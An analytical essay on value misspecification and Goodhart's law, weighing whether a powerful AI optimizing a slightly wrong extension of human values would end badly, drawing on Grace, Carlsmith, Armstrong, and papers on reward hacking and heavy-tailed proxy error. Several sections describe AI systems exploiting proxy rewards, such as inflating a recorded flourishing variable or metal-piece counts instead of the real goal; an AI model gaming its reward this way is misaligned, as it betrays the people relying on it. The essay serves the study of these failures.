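Grace doubts that small disagreements of this kind could be catastrophic. She asks what a utility function would look like if it were very close to a human one and yet an absolute disaster. She finds it hard to see how a slightly different concept of justice, or a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy, could ruin the future. People who hold the opposing view often cite an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that value is fragile. If one left out boredom, for example,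 the best possible future might consist of a single perfect moment repeated over and over. As Grace reads it, this shows that setting one component of human values to zero would be disastrous, which implies very little about smaller changes.

Grace compares human values to faces. A picture of a face without a nose no longer looks much like a face, so in that sense faces are fragile too. But machine-learning systems that generate faces do not leave out the nose. She showed eight generated faces without selecting them, and said she had only once seen a seriously wrong one, which was made of neon green goo. A person who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose. A system that has learned from many examples is much less likely to make that sort of mistake. Grace thinks that if AI learns her values as well as it has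 learned what faces look like, it may well carry them out better than she does.

However, a face generator produces pictures that resemble the ones it learned from, while a system with a goal is more like someone searching every possible image for the one that a face detector scores highest. That search can easily end in a pattern that scores very high but doesn't look like a face. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, grants that image classifiers remain vulnerable to doctored pictures that would not fool a human. A system also has no examples to imitate when people want it to achieve something no human has achieved. The generated faces are good evidence that machines can learn what good worlds are typically like, but not that the world with the highest learned score will be good.

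A small difference between the score people care about and the score a system has learned is safe if it is small for every available option. Call these scores *u* and *v*, and suppose that they never differ by more than ε on any available option. Then the option that is best by *v* can fall at most 2ε short of the best available score on *u*, because *v* may be up to ε too high for the option the system picks and up to ε too low for the option that is best by *u*. If ε is 3 points out of 100, people lose at most 6 points.

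A small error in the weights is safe in this way. If the system gives liberty a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.50, its score for any world is off by at most 0.05 × 100 = 5 points, so people lose at most 10. Grace is therefore right about valuing satisfaction slightly too much. But the guarantee requires the error to be small on every option the system could choose, and training only shows that it is small on average across familiar cases. A learned score could be nearly perfect for every society that has existed and still be 90 points too high for one that nobody has thought of.

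The guarantee is also uninformative for the wide range of weightings that Armstrong considers. If one candidate gives liberty a weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, their scores for a single world can differ by 60 points, and 2ε is then 120, which exceeds the scale's maximum of 100. For differences that large, Armstrong relies on the human tendency to diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before.

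Even if a wide range of extensions leads to the same choice, a small step outside that range can reverse it. Suppose that a candidate scores a world by its happiness minus *k* times its suffering. For every *k* below 100, an inhabited world with 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering scores higher than an empty world with none of either, so two people could disagree by a factor of fifty about how bad suffering is and still make the same choice. At *k* = 101, the empty world scores higher. Armstrong caught himself on this point in the AXRP interview, saying that he had to be careful because he was talking about the range of possible trade-offs. He claimed that a great many of them turn out well, not that all of them do.

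Carlsmith shares some of Armstrong's optimism but not this part of it. He accepts that if a system optimizes extremely hard for long-term goals that are not exactly right, the result will be roughly worthless by human standards, unless the goals also put real weight on something that is exactly right. He would rather build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, because he thinks such systems can tolerate more error, just as a classifier can sort cat pictures well enough without matching human judgment on every picture. He answers the worry that too many functions fit the training data by saying that machine-learning systems generalize to new cases better than that worry implies. This is some reason to hope that a system will end up close to what its makers intended, but he does not think it is a reason to let the system remake the future by itself.

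### The same goods, or different ones

Lives and paintings, or liberty and pain, are convenient examples because everyone already agrees that both items belong on the list, but this isn't true of several of Armstrong's other examples. The notes from the Future of Life Institute quote him as saying that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that the first three are relatively easy to deal with but the last is not. To illustrate how values are underdefined, he describes a dubious politician who wins an election and begins to govern in an authoritarian way. People may classify this as tyranny, which they should resist, or as the normal process of democracy, which they should tolerate until they can vote him out. Two people who give exactly the same weight to democracy and to resisting tyranny could still disagree about what to do, because they classify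 the situation differently.

Armstrong says in the AXRP interview that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and everything else is fairly clear, and that some of the worst fights are about embryos and fetuses, where it isn't. The concept would be much harder to apply if large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive and their values only partly overlapped with ours. Armstrong suggests either drawing the boundary generously or not allowing such cases to arise. Either policy might work, but neither involves weighing goods that people already agree on.

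Filan's remark about turning off everyone's consciousness suggests a worse case. In ordinary life, people who smile, joke with their friends and say they are happy are also conscious. Suppose one candidate for "happiness" counts this behaviour and another counts the experience behind it. The two agree about everyone who has ever lived, and the behavioural candidate contains no arbitrary dates. But it would give the highest score to a world of machines that act cheerful but feel nothing, while the other would give that world zero. This could be described as an extreme difference in weights, because ignoring a good amounts to giving it a weight of zero, but it would then be the kind of change that Grace set aside when she distinguished small errors from missing noses.

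Even people who closely resemble each other can differ in this way. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about suffering. They share habits of thought and even blogging communities. Yet taken to the extreme, classical utilitarian values lead to a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarian values lead to an empty one.

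Armstrong treats the omission of a value as far more serious than a distortion. In *The low cost of human preference incoherence* he explains why his synthesis would keep people's quirks and even their biases. He feels that value is fragile, so he fears losing a valid preference more than promoting a bias to a preference by mistake. He thinks that unnecessary additions do little harm, and compares them to a government fixing the price of bread once and then leaving the market alone. Bakers make smaller loaves and more cake, and nobody loses very much. Similarly, an AI system that had to respect people's exaggerated fear of terrorism could put on an impressive show of security and spend most of its effort on the things that actually kill people. Armstrong calls this reasoning by weak analogy. One reader found the bread example worrying, because a system that can work around biases may also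 work around preferences.

He also limits the kind of future his argument covers. According to the Future of Life Institute's notes, he welcomes a hugely transformed future, but not one in which our moral categories start to break down, because he thinks a large loss is more likely than a large gain there. This sensible restriction rules out many of the worlds in which candidate extensions would disagree about what counts. But an AI system could follow it only if its idea of a moral category breaking down were roughly the same as ours, and the system would have to extend that idea to new cases too.

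The benign view is fairly strong if all the candidates value the same goods. Small errors in the weights do little damage, and diminishing returns may limit the damage from many of the larger ones. But diminishing returns do not help when a candidate leaves out a good entirely. The argument therefore depends most on its third premise, that the acceptable candidates differ only in how much they value each good, not in which goods they value.

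## The argument that strong optimization finds the cases where candidates diverge

Someone who expects harm from the choice between candidate extensions can grant that every candidate fits the familiar cases. The worry is about where a powerful system ends up once it takes one of them as its goal. The argument depends on **optimization pressure**, meaning how strongly a search favours options that score high and how many options it can reach. It runs like this:

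1. Candidates agree near the cases people learned them from and spread apart far from those cases.
2. The options that score highest on any candidate tend to lie far from the familiar cases.
3. So a search under strong pressure ends where the candidates disagree.
4. There, a high score on one candidate is little evidence of a high score on another.
5. So optimizing one candidate will probably give a poor result by the others.

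If all this is right, candidate extensions are rarely cross-acceptable under strong pressure, however well they agree about ordinary life.

### The transit map

Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex starts with physical strength. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms is not the person with the strongest grip. He then applies this point to morality, using Taleb's words Mediocristan for the familiar region and Extremistan for the region where concepts diverge. In Mediocristan, every moral theory recommends giving to charity and forbids stealing from the poor. Far enough into Extremistan, utilitarianism recommends filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality recommends spending all our time in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, singing songs of praise.

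Alexander noticed that the comparison with strength fails here. The person with the best grip still has very good arms, but a believer would find a universe of euphoric nervous tissue abominable, not second best. He therefore used a San Francisco Bay Area train map instead. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes, because they all follow the same route. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Alexander's own moral principle is something like "follow all the lines at once", so he would feel awful at either terminus.

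A reader replied that strength and morality are two cases of one process. On this account, measures of strength are highly correlated, so their extremes lie close together, while moral theories are almost uncorrelated and merely happen to agree over a small region. This seems a good way to frame the question about candidate extensions, which could resemble either case. Alexander's map doesn't settle which, because he chose rival moral theories for its termini, and two readings of a single concept may well end up closer together than those. The map also assumes that everyone follows their chosen reading to its extreme.

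### The same worry about people

Carlsmith makes a more general version of the argument in an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. Suppose a slightly wrong utility function is correlated with the true one across some limited set of options. Extreme optimization searches a much larger set, where the correlation breaks down. Once the correlation is completely gone, the highest possible score on the wrong function is no evidence about an option's true value. The best estimate of that value is the average for an option picked at random, and most people place no value on a random arrangement of matter.

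Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, and he says that someone would have to explain much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. But he asks why, if it works, it should apply only to machines. The argument sets no minimum on how much two utility functions must differ. Some of his friends would be content with the endlessly repeated perfect moment that Yudkowsky fears. People who want as much pleasure as possible might split into factions with slightly different conceptions of the best kind, which Carlsmith calls hedonium-1 and hedonium-2, and each faction would regard the other's universe as a waste. The same reasoning applies even to one person. She might read a book, fall in love or get indigestion, and her values would never be exactly the same again, so she could trust nobody with the future except herself at this moment.

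Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the future than a machine that only maximized paperclips. He also says that nobody has yet defended the strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that people's values would converge if they all reflected for long enough.

Carlsmith's extension of the argument to differences between people is awkward for pessimists who would be fairly happy with a future shaped by some decent stranger. They must think the argument fails for people, and then have to explain why it succeeds for two readings of "happiness" that a machine might learn. Carlsmith suggests looking at the human case for clues about the machine case. But those clues are limited, because no human has ever optimized a whole world. People live with one another's values partly because laws, rivals and lack of power keep anyone from taking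 those values to extremes.

### Whether the candidates must conflict

Two candidates can give very different scores without conflicting. They conflict only if one option scores better than another by the first candidate and worse by the second. The Newtonian and relativistic formulas for kinetic energy differ by less than 1% at a tenth of the speed of light and by a factor of about twelve at 99% of it. But both increase with speed, so someone who wants to maximize a particle's energy will make the same choice using either formula.

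*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when such conflicts exist. A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's actions, and *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) are the total rewards that policy π earns on average under two reward functions. The two functions are **hackable** if there are policies π and π′ with *J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′). Skalse and colleagues think of one function as the true reward and the other as a proxy for it, but their definition is symmetric, so it also applies to two candidates when neither is the true one.

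One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, a worse result never earns more than a better one, because leaving out one room can at most turn a one-room difference into a tie. If she rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although it does half as much good.

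Even when the owner names two rooms out of three, a conflict appears if the robot may also act at random, which goes beyond the original example. The robot could clean the kitchen every day and the attic on half of the days, for an average of 1.5 rooms a day, of which the owner rewards only the attic's 0.5. Cleaning only the attic every day would do less good, at 1 room a day, but earn more reward, also 1.

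Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions almost always conflict, meaning that some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Their result covers any set of policies that includes some policy and every slight variation in its action probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions avoid conflict only if one of them scores every policy equally or both rank the policies in exactly the same order. This is because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest. If the directions for two reward functions differ by one degree, about one in 180 small changes raises one reward and lowers the other.

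The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It still holds if the agent considers only policies close to the best. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, because for every reward there is at least one other reward that ranks the list somewhat differently without ever conflicting with the first.

This strongly supports the claim that candidates diverge somewhere, but it doesn't show how much anyone loses. The liberty weightings of 0.50 and 0.55, for example, are hackable, but optimizing the wrong one loses at most 10 points. A robot that maximizes the attic-and-bedroom reward still cleans two rooms out of three. The conflicting options may also be ones that no search would find. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, however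 much better that would be. They warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also conclude that learned rewards cannot be safely optimized, which follows only if "safely" means without any risk of a loss.

### Where the best options lie

A wide search is likely to go beyond familiar worlds. Suppose twenty features describe a world, and familiar worlds cover half of the possible range of each. Familiar worlds then make up (½)²⁰ of all the possibilities, or about one in a million. A system that can reach any possible world will therefore encounter almost only unfamiliar ones.

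Whether a strong optimizer selects strange worlds depends on its goal. If a score keeps rising with some feature, its maximum lies at the edge of what is possible. But a system designed to keep a room comfortable will settle on about 21°C, however wide a range of temperatures it searches. High scores therefore imply strange worlds only when more is always better. Positive emotion and life satisfaction, at least as people usually describe them, both seem to be goals of this kind.

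### The best of a million

Even when the best options are far from average, a high score on one candidate can be excellent evidence of a high score on another. Suppose Ms. Green and Mr. Red each score a million possible countries, she for positive emotion and he for satisfaction with life. Their scores follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, with a correlation of 0.9. If Ms. Green picks the country she scores highest, it will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on her scale and about 0.9 × 4.9 = 4.4 on Mr. Red's.

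Mr. Red would probably have picked another country and reached 4.9 himself, so he loses about half a standard deviation. The loss is small, since only about six of the million countries would suit him better than the one Ms. Green chose. If she searched a billion countries instead, she would reach about 6.1 and he would get about 5.5. The gap would widen slightly, but stronger optimization would still make both better off.

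So two measures can have different extremes without much harm to anyone. In this example, optimization does find a country that is the very best according to one candidate but not another, though it is superb according to all of them.

Mr. Red's expected score for Ms. Green's favourite of a million countries depends heavily on the correlation. It is 2.4 at a correlation of 0.5, average at zero, and −2.4 at −0.5, which would make her favourite worse by his standard than about 99% of the others. But a bell curve also assumes that the same correlation holds for ordinary and extreme countries, and a pessimist would deny this.

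### One enormous score

The example depends on the thin tails of the bell curve, where very large values are extremely rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show how much changes without thin tails. They write a measured score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an option and *X* is an error independent of *V*. Then they keep only the options with *U* ≥ *t* and examine how the average of *V* changes as *t* rises.

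The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is **heavy-tailed** if the probability that it exceeds *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Returns on financial investments are a well-known example of a heavy-tailed quantity. Kwa and colleagues prove two results for independent errors, each with slightly stronger conditions on the tails than the words "light" and "heavy" suggest:

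- If the error has a sufficiently light tail and *V* has no upper limit, the average of *V* grows without limit as *t* rises.
- If the error has a heavy tail and the tail of *V* is sufficiently lighter, the average of *V* falls back to what it was before any selection.

The difference is in how a very high sum of true value and error is most likely to arise. When both follow bell curves, an option is far more likely to be fairly high on both than extremely high on either. When the error is heavy-tailed, one enormous error is more likely than any combination of moderately large values, so the options with the highest sums have enormous errors and ordinary true value.

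The result also applies when neither of two candidates is the true one but their scores share a part. Let *c* be the shared part, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the parts peculiar to each candidate, so that *u*₁ = *c* + *e*₁ and *u*₂ = *c* + *e*₂. If the three parts are independent, selecting for high *u*₁ raises *u*₂ only by raising *c*. When *e*₁ is light-tailed and *c* has no upper limit, selecting harder for *u*₁ keeps raising *u*₂. When *e*₁ has a much heavier tail than *c*, the benefit to *u*₂ eventually disappears. The tail of *e*₂ matters only if someone optimizes *u*₂, so it may be harmless to optimize one candidate and risky to optimize the other.

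The example of Ms. Green and Mr. Red is the light-tailed case, in which the shared part supplies 90% of the variation in each score. For a heavy-tailed case, let *c* follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let each peculiar part exceed *x* with probability 1/(10*x*)³, for *x* above 0.1. A peculiar part above 1 then occurs once in a thousand options, one above 10 once in a million, and one above 100 once in a billion. The peculiar parts are usually tiny, so the correlation between the two scores is 0.99, higher than the 0.9 in the light-tailed case. The table gives the approximate score on the second candidate, in standard deviations above average, of the option that scores highest on the first.

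| Options searched | Light tails, correlation 0.9 | Heavy tails, correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| A million | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| A billion | 5.5 | 0.04 |

Someone who compared the two pairs of candidates on a thousand options would prefer the heavy-tailed pair, because its candidates are more highly correlated and the option chosen by one scores slightly better by the other. The heavy-tailed pair does worse only in larger searches.

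A system can run into this problem without behaving very differently from usual. If an agent behaves normally but one time in a thousand produces a scoring error worth 1,000 points, its average score rises by about a point. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average scores while staying arbitrarily close to ordinary behaviour, by a standard statistical measure of distance, and do no more good than before. They prove only that such policies exist, not that training would find one.

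The reassuring result for light tails also requires the error to be independent of the thing being measured, which real errors seldom are. Suppose that *V* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the independent error follows one with a standard deviation of 2. The average of *V* is then a fifth of the measured score and rises with it without limit. Now make the measurement more accurate by removing the error from every option except the mediocre ones, whose *V* lies between −1 and 1. A very high score is now much likelier to come from a mediocre option with a large error than from an excellent one measured correctly. As the score rises, the average of *V* tends to 1, because the better mediocre options need a smaller error to reach a high score. Kwa and colleagues, who devised this example, say that the average tends to 0, but they are right that it no longer grows without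 limit.

They also tested two open-source reward models, which score the answers of language models, and the scores looked light-tailed. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't show that they are independent.

### Useless or harmful

An option that is only average by the other candidate's standard is disappointing, but not necessarily disastrous. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a **weak** Goodhart's law, under which pushing a measure further eventually becomes useless for the goal, from a **strong** one, under which it becomes harmful. They too add an independent error to a goal, then calculate the correlation between the measure and the goal among the options that score highest on the measure.

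If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, this correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal can only vary between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the goal improves at first and then levels off, which is the weak law. If the error instead follows a power law, an especially heavy-tailed distribution, the goal improves and then gets worse. If both follow power laws, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When the error's tail is much lighter, the measure becomes an excellent guide among the top options.

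An independent error can make the correlation negative. Among options whose measure exceeds some high threshold, the worse an option really is, the larger the error it needed to get there. A power-law error that exceeds a large value usually exceeds it by a wide margin, and the margin grows with the value. The worst options therefore tend to exceed the threshold by the most, so a search for the highest measure will favour them.

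El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from this. If the errors are thick-tailed and the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the figure is 14%. But with bell curves and a correlation of 0.9, Ms. Green could safely select one country in a million. A correlation observed among ordinary cases is therefore almost useless for predicting the effect of a strong search unless we also know something about the tails.

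In the model with a bounded goal, heavy optimization is "harmful" only in the sense that it undoes the benefit of moderate optimization. The goal ends up back at its original average, not below it. With a powerful system, this could still be a catastrophe if the average is taken over random arrangements of matter, as in Carlsmith's version of the argument. But if the options are all fairly decent countries, the average one is also fairly decent.

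Strong optimization can produce worse-than-average outcomes only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error is zero on average and equally variable at every level of the goal, but very large errors are more likely when the goal is going badly. Optimizing the measure harder then makes terrible outcomes more likely, and the expected harm grows without limit. Something similar could happen to Mr. Red. If the easiest way to produce extreme positive emotion were a drug that made people neglect everything else in their lives, the countries he thinks worst would score highest on Ms. Green's scale.

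In their small simulation of a recommender system, an algorithm recommends a hundred items to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure and the goal use the same formula for satisfaction and differ only in the number that sets how easily tastes drift. Over 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between measure and goal was 0.8. Yet the version that did best on the measure scored 61,099 on it and only 986 on the goal, where 56,539 was attainable. A small difference in a formula can therefore make a large difference to the result. However, this is a toy model, and its formula gives huge rewards for near-perfect matches between item and taste, which makes extreme scores much more likely.

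### When the old relationship stops holding

People often use "Goodhart's law" for all of these failures, but Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds. Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure's error is independent of the goal. Selecting for a high measure then also selects for a high error, so the chosen option will usually be worse than it looks. They consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure. But if the errors are light-tailed and affect all options equally, the option with the highest measure is still the best bet.

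In extremal Goodhart, the search moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. This can happen because people learned a simplified version of the relationship. A curve may look straight over the observed range because the terms that bend it are too small to notice there. Newton's formula for energy is a simplification of this kind. The relationship can also fail because different laws apply in the new region. Wind speed increases with height differently above the atmosphere's boundary layer than within it, and even careful measurements near the ground would not show this.

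The other two kinds need someone to intervene. In causal Goodhart, the intervention breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal, as when a builder puts so many windmills in a windy place that they slow the wind. In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

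The argument about candidate extensions is mainly about extremal Goodhart, the fear that candidates that agree in one region may have a different relationship in another. A few unfamiliar options are enough to make this fear reasonable. If a hundred of the million countries in the earlier example are replaced with strange ones that are 10 standard deviations above average for emotion and 10 below average for satisfaction, the overall correlation drops only from 0.9 to 0.88. Someone who examined a thousand countries at random would have less than a 10% chance of seeing a strange one. But Ms. Green's search for the highest emotion will pick one of the hundred every time, and Mr. Red will get a country worse than any he has imagined.

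The hundred strange countries could instead be 10 standard deviations above average on both scales. Both people would then be delighted, and the evidence from ordinary countries would look nearly the same. If the strange countries were high for emotion and scattered around the average for satisfaction, the result would be Carlsmith's random draw. So the premise that success on one candidate is little evidence of success on another needs a reason why the candidates would diverge in the unfamiliar region. One possible reason is that they compete for the same resources.

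### When optimizing the proxy is still the best bet

Armstrong makes a related point in *All I know is Goodhart*. Let *U* be the true goal, *V* the proxy, and *W* = *U* − *V* the difference. Suppose an agent knows *V* but knows nothing about *W* except that any difference is as likely as its opposite. Then for every possible true goal *V* + *W*, there is an equally likely one *V* − *W*. When the agent averages over all of them, the differences cancel and leave *V*. An agent that wants to do as well as possible by the true goal, on average, will therefore maximize the proxy without restraint, even though it knows the proxy is imperfect.

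This result is about averages, and an option with a high average can still fail on one candidate. If two candidates are equally likely, the agent prefers an option that scores 95 on one and 25 on the other to an option that scores 55 on both, even if 50 is good enough on each.

People usually know more about their proxy than that it is imperfect. Armstrong gives the example of a factory that is supposed to make nails, where the proxy counts straight pieces of metal. As the system running the factory becomes more powerful, the number of pieces soars and the number of real nails collapses. The symmetry assumption requires the agent to take the mirror image of the true goal as seriously as the goal itself. Here the mirror image is twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which would rise even faster than the number of pieces. Nobody thinks the owner might have wanted that,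 and people who rule it out are already using information about what owners of nail factories want.

Fear of Goodhart's law can itself be such information. Someone who fears that maximizing the proxy *V* would do harm believes that it would lower *U* relative to the default policy. If maximizing *V* would raise it by 1,000 points, then *W* must fall by more than 1,000 points. This excludes at least half of the possible differences, weighted by probability. The rest no longer cancel, so an agent that averages over them no longer simply maximizes the proxy. The more powerful the agent, the more it could raise *V*, and the more possibilities the belief excludes.

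Armstrong admits that this isn't enough to find the true goal, and one reader doubted that it would do much. The belief concerns only the policy that is best by the proxy. Unless the agent knows how that policy resembles others, it can look for a different way to get a very high score, which the belief doesn't cover. Metal pieces that are not nails come in many shapes, and the owner would have to know what was wrong with the first batch to recognise the fault in the next.

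## How the result depends on what the candidates value and how they trade off

Candidate extensions that value the same goods may still compete for the resources that produce them, and this can do harm. In an invented example, a government has a budget *B*, and each unit of money buys one unit of either *x*, which makes people feel good, or *y*, which makes them more satisfied with their lives. Ms. Green and Mr. Red value both goods, but she gives *x* a weight of 0.7 and *y* a weight of 0.3, and he does the reverse.

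Suppose first that value is linear, so each unit of a good adds as much as the one before. Ms. Green scores a country at 0.7*x* + 0.3*y*, so she spends the whole budget, *B*, on *x*. Mr. Red, who reverses the two weights, scores the result at 0.3*B*. He would have spent everything on *y* and reached 0.7*B*, so her choice is 0.4*B* worse by his scoring. The difference is 40 points if the budget is 100, and 400,000 if it is a million.

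Now suppose that returns diminish, and that the value of each good is the logarithm of its amount. Ms. Green maximizes 0.7 ln *x* + 0.3 ln *y*. An extra unit of *x* adds about 0.7/*x* and an extra unit of *y* about 0.3/*y*, and these are equal when she spends 70% of the budget on *x* and 30% on *y*. Mr. Red would have preferred the opposite split. He loses

0.7 ln(0.7*B*/0.3*B*) + 0.3 ln(0.3*B*/0.7*B*) = 0.4 ln(7/3) ≈ 0.34,

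and *B* cancels. He would lose the same amount if he could divide the money himself but had 29% less of it.

The linear case is less hopeless than a loss of 400,000 points suggests, because Mr. Red's score also rises with the budget. If 60 points is good enough for him, he rejects Ms. Green's country when the budget is 100 and accepts it when the budget is 200. But if he insists on at least half of the score he could have had, he rejects it at every budget, because he always gets three sevenths of that score.

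With logarithms, moderate differences in the weights do limited damage, but extreme differences do a lot. In the table, Mr. Red's weights stay at 0.3 and 0.7, while the government's weight on *y* varies.

| Government's weight on *y* | Mr. Red's loss | Equivalent cut in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 64% |
| 0.01 | 2.62 | 93% |
| 0.001 | 4.22 | 98.5% |
| 0 | unlimited | all of it |

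A larger budget can make up for any of these losses except the last. With a weight of 0.01 on *y*, a budget 14 times as large leaves Mr. Red as well off as if he had controlled the original one. With a weight of zero, the government buys no *y*, however large its budget. The loss is infinite only because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which makes having none of a good infinitely bad. If Mr. Red valued the goods using ln(1 + *x*) and ln(1 + *y*) instead, his loss would be finite but would grow with the budget.

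Leaving out a real value also does more damage than including an unnecessary one, as Armstrong holds. Someone who cares only about *x* would lose 1.2 under Mr. Red's government, equivalent to a 70% cut. That loss is large, but more money can make up for it.

### A robot that is 50.1% sure

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) considers a robot that is unsure which of two reward functions is right and cannot find out. Each turn, it can move one square left or right, or stay put. One reward function gives 1 point for each turn on the left square, the other gives 1 point for each turn on the right square, and neither gives any points for the square in between. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the first and 49.9% to the second. To get the highest reward on average, it goes to the left square and stays there forever.

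Armstrong argues that supporters of either square should approve in advance of the rule "go to the likelier square", even though it looks like a clear case of Goodhart's law, since a tiny difference in probability makes the right-hand square irrelevant. Suppose someone wants the robot on the right but doesn't yet know which square it will think more likely. If the chances are even, the rule gives her half a point per turn on average. A robot that shuttled back and forth without pausing would give her only a quarter of a point, because it would spend half its turns in the middle. She has reason to object to the rule only once she learns that the robot favours the left.

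Approval in advance is weaker than cross-acceptability, because the robot that goes left still scores zero by the other function. It also depends on the chances being even. Armstrong thinks the intended reward function will often start at a disadvantage, because designers tend to write proxies that are too simple and a learner that penalizes complexity will prefer those proxies to the intended function. In the worst case, the intended function is not among the robot's candidates. Someone who knew this would not agree to let the robot follow the more likely candidate.

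The robot behaves better if it has a good compromise available. Armstrong adds an option that pays 0.7 by the left function and 0.5 by the right one, along with its mirror image. The first option has an expected value of 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 = 0.600, which beats the 0.501 from staying on the left square. The robot would stay on the left square only if it were more than 62.5% sure of the left function.

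He then replaces the compromise with an option that is worth 1.5 by the left function and −0.1 by the right one, again with a mirror image. Its expected value is 0.501 × 1.5 − 0.499 × 0.1 = 0.702, so the robot takes it and does worse by the right function than if it had done nothing. A reader of the post pointed out that adding the two values does not explain the difference between these cases, because the harmful option has the higher total, 1.4 against 1.2. Cross-acceptability depends on the lower value, which is 0.5 for the compromise and −0.1 for the harmful option.

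### Rounded and flat boundaries

The best available compromises form a **Pareto boundary**, the set of options where nobody can raise one candidate's score without lowering another's. If we plot Ms. Green's score against Mr. Red's for every way of spending the budget, the boundary is straight when value is linear and bulges outwards when it is logarithmic. Suppose the government gives Ms. Green's weights a probability *p* of being right and maximizes the average score. With linear value, a unit of *x* is worth 0.3 + 0.4*p* and a unit of *y* is worth 0.7 − 0.4*p*, so lowering *p* from 0.501 to 0.499 moves the whole budget from *x* to *y*. With logarithmic value, the same change lowers the share spent on *x* from 50.04% to 49.96%.

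Armstrong makes the same point in general terms, that a small error has a small effect where the boundary is rounded but can move the outcome from one end to the other where it is flat. But a rounded boundary mainly protects a system that averages over several candidates. A system that has settled on one candidate goes to that candidate's end of the boundary, whatever its shape. With logarithms and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, that end is tolerable because both candidates value both goods. If the system's candidate ignored *y*, the system would choose a point with no *y*, even though the boundary would still be rounded.

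Armstrong also gives the robot itself diminishing returns. After *n* turns on a square, the next turn there gives a reward of 1/(log *n* + 1), which falls slowly as *n* grows. He states without proof that if the robot discounts future rewards and gives both functions some probability, its best policy is to keep returning to both squares forever. He thinks much of people's fear of Goodhart's law arises because they know that a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun would be worse than one with both, while the reward functions they discuss are usually linear.

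But diminishing returns won't make a system cautious in practice if they diminish too slowly. If the robot is 99% sure of the left function and the logarithm is natural, a first visit to the right becomes worthwhile only when 0.99/(ln *n* + 1) falls below 0.01, after about 10⁴² turns. If the total value of the time on each square were the logarithm of the number of turns there, the robot would instead spend roughly 1% of its time on the right.

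A system that averages candidates must also put their scores on a common scale. If someone records the right square's reward in cents, that square pays 100 per turn. The expected reward is then 49.9 from the right and 0.501 from the left, so the robot goes right, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

A careful programmer would notice the cents, but it is harder to notice that one candidate is much easier to satisfy than another. Giving people flourishing lives is difficult, but increasing a variable meant to record flourishing lives may be easy, and a system that gives both candidates some probability will put most of its effort into the variable. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the prize's value. Among many candidates, a few will probably be very easy to satisfy and not too unlikely.

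His remedy is **normalization**, rescaling the candidates before averaging them. For example, a programmer could set the result of doing nothing at 0 and the best attainable result at 1. Armstrong says that every standard method introduces some distortion. The 0-to-1 scale would give a candidate that the system can barely improve as much influence as one that it can improve enormously. Normalization makes no difference to a system that optimizes a single candidate, because multiplying all of that candidate's scores by 100 doesn't change which option is best.

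### Candidates that work against each other

Ms. Green and Mr. Red compete for money, but both would welcome a larger budget. With **antagonistic candidates**, a gain on one is itself a loss on the other. Armstrong's example pairs keeping people happy with negative utilitarianism, under which only suffering matters. A reader of his post expected limited resources to make most candidates conflict in this way. Armstrong replied that people in an economy also compete for resources, yet most gain from one another's activity.

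Suppose every life contains 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering. One candidate scores a world by the logarithm of its total happiness, and the other by the negative of its total suffering. If a powerful system maximizing the first score increases the population from a billion to a trillion, that score rises by ln 1,000, or about 7 points, while the second falls from minus a billion to minus a trillion. Diminishing returns on happiness don't prevent this, because the system will keep adding people as long as each one raises its score at all. Armstrong likewise says that diminishing returns soften the milder kind of conflict but cannot solve the kind where a gain on one candidate lowers the other.

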